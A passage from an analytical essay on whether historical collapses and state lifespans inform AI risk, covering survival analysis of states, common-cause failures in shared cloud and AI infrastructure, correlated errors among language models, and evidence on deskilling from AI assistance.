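Some archaeologists object that the word "collapse" exaggerates the loss. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), argue that societies usually adapt and that outsiders too readily describe living peoples as vanished. Their best example is the Maya, whose southern cities emptied in the eighth and ninth centuries CE but who have millions of descendants today. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo also say, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, that the Maya case could be an example of resilience and transformation. Guy Middleton keeps the word but applies it mainly to states and their ruling institutions, because peoples and cultures seldom end with them.

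This is a good corrective to stories about lost civilisations, and it fits Tainter's definition of collapse, which concerns offices and ranks and doesn't require a people to disappear. But the survival of a culture is weak evidence about deaths, because a language can survive even when most of its speakers die. Around 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Incas, which Kemp cites as a sign of how well cultures endure. Yet by the estimates Jehn repeats, conquest and imported disease killed up to 90% of the people of the Americas.

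### How long did states last?

To estimate how often societies collapsed, researchers need a list of societies that weren't chosen for their dramatic ends. The closest is Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which gives start and end dates for more than 440 states. Kemp collected the dates from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia and Seshat, a large databank of historical societies. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that takes resources from the people of a territory and imposes rules on them. The states lasted 326 years on average, while empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged 155.

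*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tests whether states become more likely to end as they age. It uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to patients and engineers to machines. The central quantity is the hazard, which here is the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If age makes no difference, the hazard is constant and lifespans follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

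The team, which included Kemp, applied this to 324 states from MOROS that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and separately to 291 from Seshat. In both sets the hazard rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. As Kemp explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end when a succession is disputed or the ruling family loses power. They also tried early and late dates for each state, since historians disagree about when many of them ended. The Byzantine Empire, for example, might have ended in 1453, in 1204 or in the seventh century, when it lost huge amounts of territory.

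In the study, a state's risk of collapse stops rising at two hundred years, and many states lasted much longer. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) misreports that figure, the study's best-known, as an average. People's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* points out.

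If states do age, both main theories of collapse could explain why. Inequality might build up over two centuries, as Kemp would expect, or the burden of complexity might grow, as Tainter would expect. Kemp also cites archaeological evidence that societies lose their ability to recover. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, and their populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before each collapse.

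The ageing may be an illusion, however. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, observes that a state that lasted ten years may have left no trace, or historians may have classed it as a revolt. Seshat mostly samples history once a century, so its compilers can easily miss a state that began and ended between two sampling dates. Young states would then look safer than they were. Wand gave every state a constant hazard λ<sub>s</sub>, and assumed that the chance of a state getting into the records grows with its age *t* at a rate λ<sub>p</sub>. The number of recorded states that lived *t* years is then proportional to

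*e*<sup>−λ<sub>s</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *e*<sup>−λ<sub>p</sub>*t*</sup>)

The first factor falls with age and the second rises, so together they produce a peak like the one in the data. This model fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model does, and it fits the Seshat data slightly less well. Both models have the same number of adjustable quantities. Wand says he has not refuted the ageing result, but his model shows that the lifespans alone can't establish it.

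*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) studied 168 empires that lasted 298 years on average, and its data are also consistent with a constant risk of collapse. The median lifespan was 210 years, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with that average predicts. A formal test found no significant departure from the curve, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had fitted the curve to the same data. An earlier study of 41 empires by Samuel Arbesman found the same shape, with an average of about 220 years. Roman describes a third possibility, that long survival is a sign of robustness, so the oldest institutions have the most years ahead of them. A 200-year-old state could therefore be at its most fragile, at average risk or unusually safe, depending on which assumption is right.

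### What a 300-year average implies

Suppose states last 300 years on average and face the same risk of ending each year. The chance of a state surviving *t* years is then *e*<sup>−*t*/300</sup>. For a century this is *e*<sup>−1/3</sup>, or about 0.72, so a state has about a 28% chance of ending within a century. Over two centuries the chance is 49%, less than double, because only states that survive the first century can end in the second.

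The estimated chance per century depends heavily on the average lifespan used. Kemp's figure of 326 years gives 26%, Arbesman's 220 gives 37%, and the 155 years of the largest empires gives 48%. The chance would also be higher if the records miss short-lived states. In Wand's model, the average recorded lifespan is 1/λ<sub>s</sub> + 1/(λ<sub>s</sub> + λ<sub>p</sub>), while the true average is only the first term. If the two rates were equal, a recorded average of 300 years would mean a true average of 200 and a 39% chance per century.

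### Why this is not a base rate for AI catastrophe

The 28% is the chance that a state ends, not the chance that a society like ours collapses this century. Kemp writes that most states did not end in societal collapse. In MOROS, Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, and so can a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. When one kingdom absorbed another, the farmers usually kept working the same fields under a new king. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, warns that the current version does not separate collapses from changes of ruler.

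No one has counted the true collapses, so any correction has to use invented numbers. If one ending in ten was a collapse, the 28% becomes a little under 3% per century. If one in five of those collapses killed a large share of the population, the chance of such a deadly collapse is about 0.6% per century. The true fractions could be higher or lower, but they affect the result far more than whether the average state lasted 220 years or 326.

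The famous cases can't be used to estimate these fractions, because writers chose them for having collapsed. Tainter's list, for example, contains only collapses. MOROS is the one large list that also includes societies that ended in other ways, but it omits some of the best-known collapses. Kemp left out 30 societies, including the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, because their dates were too uncertain or because he could not tell whether they were states.

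The cases are also not independent. The Hittites and Ugarit may have fallen to the same drought, and Rome's expansion ended Carthage, Macedon, Pergamon and Ptolemaic Egypt. Counting each as a separate case makes the data look more precise than they are. With 168 independent empires, an average of about 300 years has a margin of error of roughly 45 years. If the endings came in groups of six with a shared cause, the sample would give only about as much information as 28 independent cases. The margin would grow to about 110 years, and the chance of an empire ending in a given century could be anywhere from 22% to 41%.

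The AI catastrophes that most worry people would kill a great many people or permanently end human control. Few ancient collapses came close to killing on that scale, and none came close to permanently ending human control. According to Jehn, the worst mass deaths usually came when empires expanded, as in the conquest of the Americas, rather than when they fell apart. Any estimate of how often mass death has occurred would therefore have to include conquests that lists of collapses leave out.

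Scheffer and his colleagues did not offer a forecast. Resource reports that they left out recent states partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave in fundamentally different ways. In a University of Exeter release, Scheffer says that modern societies should not expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones. That claim about mechanisms is reasonable, and it can be true even if the ancient rate of collapse is no guide to the modern one.

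### Did anyone cause these collapses?

The base-rate argument for giving structural failure a larger share of AI risk is that there have been many unplanned breakdowns and no machine takeovers. But some collapses involved deliberate attacks, as when the Sea Peoples attacked cities and the Goths sacked Rome. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest, coups, droughts and earthquakes among the immediate causes of states ending. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in the Washington State University release that such shocks are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

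The share of collapses that were structural depends heavily on the definition. In a hypothetical set of 100 collapses, 60 might be conquests, 25 coups and 15 cases with no attacker. The structural share would be 15% if only the last group counted, but it could be nearly 100% if the definition covered every case where nobody intended the wider breakdown. The fall of the Western Roman Empire is a conquest on Heather's account, in which outsiders defeated a government that understood the danger and fought back. The Greek palaces are harder to classify because no one knows who or what burned most of them.

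Neither way of counting invaders helps the argument much. If they count as agents, the record is full of hostile takeovers by outsiders and gives at least as much reason to fear a deliberate seizure of power as structural failure. If they count as triggers, so would a hostile AI that attacked a weakened society, and deliberate takeover and structural failure could no longer be treated as separate shares of the total risk. The fact that no machine has seized power adds little in either case, because for almost all of recorded history no machine could have tried.

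## Do shared AI systems make modern institutions fail together?

The lifespans of ancient societies are a poor guide to AI, so the argument from precedent has to rely on the mechanisms of collapse. Interdependence is the easiest mechanism to study today because companies publish records of their failures. In the Bronze Age network model, losing two states together did the worst damage, and a single drought could have ruined both. Banks, hospitals and airlines could be exposed in the same way if they rely on the same AI system, or on different systems that depend on the same supplier.

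### What an AI service depends on

A software firm usually builds a bank's customer-service chatbot, using a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs in data centres, often on computing power rented from a cloud company. The data centres need chips, electricity and cooling.

The chips come from the fewest suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI. If TSMC's factories stopped, though, existing data centres would keep running, and the chip shortage would build up over months.

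A power failure acts much faster. In May 2026 lightning disturbed the voltage and affected cooling at a Microsoft cloud region in the western United States. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two availability zones and that the disruption lasted 22 hours. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power and cooling, so customers often use one zone as the backup for another.

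Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly nine-tenths of what businesses spent on access to language models. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted that competition in hardware had increased, but also that global technology companies controlled more parts of the AI supply chain.

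Market shares can understate the problem, because competitors sometimes share equipment. In 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, whose chatbot Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. The site has over 220,000 AI chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month. A business that pays for both Claude and Grok, keeping one as a backup, may therefore depend on SpaceX for both.

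### Why backups fail together

Backups are vulnerable to common-cause failures, as the Bronze Age states were to drought. The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s for nuclear power. Let *q* be the chance that one system fails, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with all the others. The chance that *n* systems fail together is then approximately

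*P* = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]<sup>*n*</sup>

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every system happens to fail separately. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of failing.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 1/100 | All fail, if β = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
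| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, three backup systems are about a thousand times more likely to all fail together than three independent ones. Adding a fourth makes almost no difference. Cutting the shared fraction to a hundredth makes the three about ten times less likely to all fail together, so a buyer who can afford only one improvement should usually choose a more independent backup over another similar one.

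Nuclear engineers can estimate β from the records of many similar pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for AI providers, so the value of one tenth in the table is only an illustration. The model also leaves out cascades. When one provider fails, its customers may all switch to a second, which then fails under the extra load although nothing was wrong with it.

Sharing a supplier can create a structural risk even when it is a good decision for each customer. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own computers, which are down 3% of the time, and then all move to one cloud service that is down only 1% of the time. The average number of hospitals without computers falls from three to one. Before the move, however, patients could nearly always go to another hospital, but now all 100 hospitals lose their computers at the same time for about 88 hours a year.

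### What recent outages stopped

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally. Technicians had to repair them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The crash couldn't spread from one computer to another, and organisations that used other operating systems or security software kept working.

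Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in Northern Virginia, where an automated system deleted the internet address of a widely used database. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but other services that depended on the database took about fifteen hours to recover fully. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks, among others. Amazon runs each region separately, so most services in its other regions kept working, though some customers elsewhere relied on functions in Virginia without realising it.

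Four weeks later Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, distributed a file too large for its software to read. The software crashed across its network, and many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X, although the language models had not failed. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file and had most traffic flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare failed again on 5 December, for about 25 minutes.

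Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok failed at 6:30 Pacific time and stayed down for three and a half hours. Claude developed errors at about the same time and recovered by 9:16. ChatGPT followed at 7:43 because of a routing error, which OpenAI fixed in 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), though ChatGPT had more errors later. Cursor, a coding tool that can use several companies' models, also had trouble and blamed Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

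SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, blamed its Memphis data centre for the outage and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents a data centre there, so Grok and Claude may well have failed for the same reason, but Anthropic reported only an infrastructure issue. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no large failure at the time that could explain all three outages.

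Published uptime figures give a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT and Claude would fail together by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website over ninety days, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the failures were independent, both would be down for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or just under 3 minutes in ninety days. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes, but one overlap of that length every three years would give the same average. A single morning is therefore too little evidence to rule out chance, although Grok's failure during the same hours makes pure coincidence harder to believe.

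Microsoft's outage of 12–13 November 2026 lasted far longer. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in Windows, gateways that were offline, and a surge of traffic caused when the meeting service Teams switched to its backup. Microsoft products failed in 74 countries and territories for most of a day. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of late prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase came to a halt. According to Financial Express, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS put insured losses at $300–500 million. But the police still had telephones, and Air India and IndiGo kept flying despite losing email support.

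CityNews lists three other failures within four weeks of this one. A power fault at a Google data centre in London disrupted banking apps, a router replacement led to the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years, and a hardware fault delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. These had separate causes, and some clustering is normal. One tracker counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, or one every 17 days, so about two would be expected in any four weeks. The same tracker has counted 62 since January 2020, so the average before 2026 was about seven a year. Outages may have become more common, or the tracker may have missed many of the earlier ones.

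None of these outages turned into a general breakdown. In most cases engineers found the fault within hours and could restore an earlier version that worked, while the power grid, the telephone network and most physical equipment kept running. Staff also had other ways to do the most urgent work, though these help only if people remember how to use them. But short outages are weak evidence of what a long one would do, and no large economy has yet had to manage for weeks without its main cloud or AI providers.

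### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A wrong answer from an AI model is harder to detect than an outage. People often check one model's answer by asking another, but this works only if the second model makes different mistakes.

Much of the research on this problem began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). "Monoculture" is the farming term for planting one crop everywhere, which lets one disease destroy it all. The paper models two firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. If both use the algorithm, both overlook the good applicants it underrates. Two less accurate rankings with different errors can find better people overall, yet each firm may still do better for itself by using the algorithm. Monoculture can therefore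 lower the average quality of decisions even if no system fails.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike language models are in their mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

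On the first leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

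Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Its basic form is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> how often they would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are in fact right or wrong together on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

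Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models were more alike. They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the markers favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen marker judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A company that uses one AI to check another could therefore miss the errors the two have in common.

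These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Random choice is a low baseline, because a well-written test includes tempting wrong answers, and people also tend to choose the same ones. When the answer key is wrong, two models that agree on the right answer are also counted as making the same mistake. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither could establish why the errors coincide. The tendency for errors to coincide more among more accurate models is still a warning, because buyers prefer the most accurate models.

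Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the agreement between models is desirable, because good recruiters would also reject many of the same people.

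Two papers defend shared algorithms more directly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single shared system can combine the judgements of several algorithms, and in its simulations such a system chose better candidates than separate algorithms did. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Both results concern the average quality of decisions. A combined system may well make better decisions while it works, but if all its users depend on it, they will all stop when it fails.

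### Why financial regulators worry

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority measured how far British financial firms share AI suppliers. The three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell at the same time.

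In August 2007, before modern AI, several investment funds that used mathematical models lost heavily within a few days, while the stock market as a whole hardly moved. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold its shares in a hurry. Other funds held many of the same shares because their models had picked them too, so the falling prices forced them to sell as well. Most of the losses reversed within days. If investors rely on language models that make the same errors about the same news, many more of them could end up in the same trade, though a fund's instructions, data and risk limits also affect what it buys.

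By 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was putting more emphasis on cyberattacks. Its May article *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that advanced AI models make it much cheaper and quicker to find weaknesses in software. Banks share much of their software, cloud services and payment networks, so attackers could strike many of them through one flaw. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note published in June, therefore focuses less on new kinds of attack than on how far and fast a familiar kind could spread.

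Estimates of how much backups help can also overstate the protection they give against deliberate attacks. The beta-factor model treats shared failures as a fixed fraction of accidental ones, but an attacker will look for the weaknesses that systems share. Two banks whose systems almost never fail together by accident may still fail together in the same attack. Relying on the same supplier also helps defenders, since a supplier that repairs one flaw can protect thousands of customers at once. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers can exploit a flaw before customers install the repair, and AI speeds up both attacks and repairs.

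These warnings are hypothetical. Regulators have not yet identified a financial crisis caused by shared AI models, and they may be slow to see one coming. The FSB told the G20 in October 2025 that authorities were still in the early stages of tracking AI, and that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were especially hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

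### How much can backups and rules help?

Competition between AI providers gives customers an alternative that many ancient states lacked. A firm can write its software to switch from Claude to ChatGPT when Claude fails. This works on most days, but it works less well when the providers fail together, as they did on the morning of 3 September. Spare capacity also limits switching. Anthropic leased a rival's entire data centre because it could not keep up with demand from its own customers, so it seems unlikely that one large provider could take on all of another's users at an hour's notice.

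Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more independent as backups. A hospital that keeps one on its own machines can use it without its usual provider, cloud region or internet connection. But the hospital has to buy machines that sit idle most of the time, and competition discourages such spending. Open-weight models also give little protection against shared mistakes. The larger of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied consisted of open models, and every pair of them chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

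Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their systems and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers to oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Britain gave its regulators similar powers from the start of 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers when Amazon's outage interrupted British banking services that October.

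The IMF's Tobias Adrian wants authorities to go further and run exercises in which the whole financial system has to cope with an AI-related failure (Adrian 2026, in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*). Such an exercise could reveal that several banks plan to switch to the same backup. One bank can't easily discover this because it knows only its own plans, and testing banks one at a time would show a working backup in every case.

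## What happens when skills pass to a few specialists or to machines?

If an AI system and its backups all fail, people can still do the work, provided enough of them know how. In Mycenaean Greece and Roman Britain, some important skills had come to depend on specialists, and these skills disappeared when the specialists lost their employers or customers.

### Writing in the Mycenaean palaces

Most surviving Linear B is on clay tablets. Kelder (2024), in *Epigraphy, Archaeology, and Our Understanding of the Mycenaean World*, counts 4,105 from Knossos, 1,056 from Pylos and 304 from Thebes, but only 78 from Mycenae. Most list goods, people or debts to the palace, and none contains a poem or a treaty. The handwriting suggests that about a hundred scribes worked at Knossos and about fifty at Pylos. After the palaces were gone, nobody employed such scribes, and Greeks apparently did not write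 again until they adopted the Phoenician alphabet some four centuries later.

Kelder thinks that writing was more widespread than the tablets suggest. Archaeologists have found a tablet fragment at Iklaina, a smaller centre near Pylos, and Linear B signs on oil jars and a seal. The script's fine curves suit pen and ink better than clay, so scribes may also have used leather, papyrus or palm leaves, which would have rotted. He is right that a lack of surviving documents doesn't prove that none were written. But if many people outside the palaces could write, it is harder to explain why writing ended with the palaces. Later Greeks scratched names and jokes on cups and rocks soon after they had an alphabet, but hardly any personal writing in Linear B survives on these materials, which don't rot. The thesis *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences* also concludes that few Mycenaeans wrote,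 mainly to record the state's wealth.

It is less clear that losing the script did much harm, because people who no longer paid taxes to a palace had little use for its tax records.

### Pottery and building in post-Roman Britain

People in Britain, by contrast, still needed pots after Roman rule ended. Yet the potter's wheel disappeared there in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years, according to *A Return to Prehistory?*, an excerpt from Ward-Perkins's book on the fall of Rome (2005). Building in mortared stone and brick disappeared as well. Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* lists smelting, quarrying, tanning and plank-making among the other skills that largely vanished.

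Ward-Perkins claims that Britain's economy fell below its level before the Roman conquest of 43 CE. Southern Britain had regional pottery industries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements before the conquest, and did not reliably have them again until about 700. Skilled work survived only for the very rich. The ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century had magnificent gold jewellery, some of it made in Anglo-Saxon workshops. His grave also held a plain wheel-made pottery bottle, almost certainly a prized import, which would have been ordinary in a Roman peasant's house.

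In the book, Ward-Perkins blames specialisation. Roman Britons bought pots, tiles and tools from professionals, some of them far away, so fewer people kept the skills to supply themselves or their neighbours. When the trade failed, the local production of the Iron Age no longer existed to replace it. In the excerpt he gives a simpler explanation, that the wheel was lost because too few customers remained to support a specialist potter. The explanations are compatible, but the evidence for the first is indirect. Archaeologists can see which pots people used, but not who still knew how to make them.

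Some of the change may have been cultural. Ward-Perkins accepts that mortared building was partly a Roman style of display, which people might have chosen to drop. He doubts that this applies to the potter's wheel, which is simply a quick way to make thin-walled pots. The dates are also uncertain, because archaeologists have trouble dating pottery made after the supply of new coins ended, according to an article on the history website Brewminate. Finds around Baldock, in Hertfordshire, suggest that some potters kept working into the fifth century. That would mean the decline was slower, but it would not explain why the wheel was missing for so long afterwards.

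Italy is a more serious problem for the specialisation argument. Its economy had been more sophisticated than Britain's, yet it kept some towns, trade and coinage. Ward-Perkins replies that Italy may have fallen just as far from a higher starting point. But places with more surviving customers seem to have kept more of their crafts. Poverty and lost trade may therefore explain much of Britain's fall, even if local skills had not already been lost. Fleming (2012), in *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy*, finds that most people in Britain were profoundly poor for three or four generations.

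### When does specialisation deepen a fall?

The general claim is that the better a specialised supplier works, the fewer people keep practising the skill, and the more everyone loses if the supplier fails. Suppose 100 households each make pots worth 1 a year, until a large pottery opens and supplies each of them with pots worth 3 a year. If the pottery closes after a year, the households go back to making their own. But if it stays open for three generations, and in each generation half the families that can still make pots don't teach their children, only 12 or 13 households will know how to make pots when it closes. Until they teach the others, the village will be worse off than before the pottery opened.

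The village may still have made a good choice. Each household gained 2 a year for 75 years, or 150 in all, and would have to go 150 years without any pots to lose that much. This calculation doesn't apply to food or emergency medicine, because a family that has eaten well for 75 years still can't survive a year without food.

For the claim to hold, several things have to be true at once:

- Using the supplier replaces practice instead of adding to it.
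- Relearning the skill takes longer than people can manage without it.
- No other supplier can take over in time.
- People still need what the supplier provided.

Linear B probably fails the last condition. Few people can multiply large numbers in their heads, but mental arithmetic fails the third condition because many firms make calculators, which are unlikely to all stop working at once. AI could meet all four conditions in some kinds of work, though outages so far have been too short to test this.

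### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence that AI weakens an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

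*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the study's researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

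The study was observational, however, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms of it. The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, but chance could produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

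A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

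| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

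This is reassuring, but it isn't a strong test. AI did not improve detection by the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who use AI for most of their careers.

### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

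Workers who have AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done through Anthropic's research programme, tested this with 52 programmers. They did two short tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

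The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and fixing errors, which people need to check code that AI has written. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI, so the group without AI had more practice at fixing them.

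How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The four programmers who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 22 minutes and 65%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better ones may have preferred to write their own code. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and tested people immediately, so it doesn't show whether the low scorers would have caught up in a real job.

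Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people worked on twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and AI helped some weak participants reach that threshold. In the second trial, they screened people using a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

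In that second trial, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Here too, participants had chosen how to use the AI. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the results probably show missed practice or less willingness to try. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and people whose jobs were at stake might have tried harder.

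A loss of skill can also be hard to notice while the AI is working. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose help and those who didn't. But the AI users did better with help than they later did alone, so an employer who sees only assisted work may not know what the staff can do without it.

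### Why people have to take over at the worst moment

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can make this kind of loss dangerous. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left operators to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong. The operators got no practice while the machines worked. When a machine failed, they needed more skill than normal because the plant was usually in an abnormal state. An operator who was out of practice might overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the machine or his own mistake was causing the trouble.

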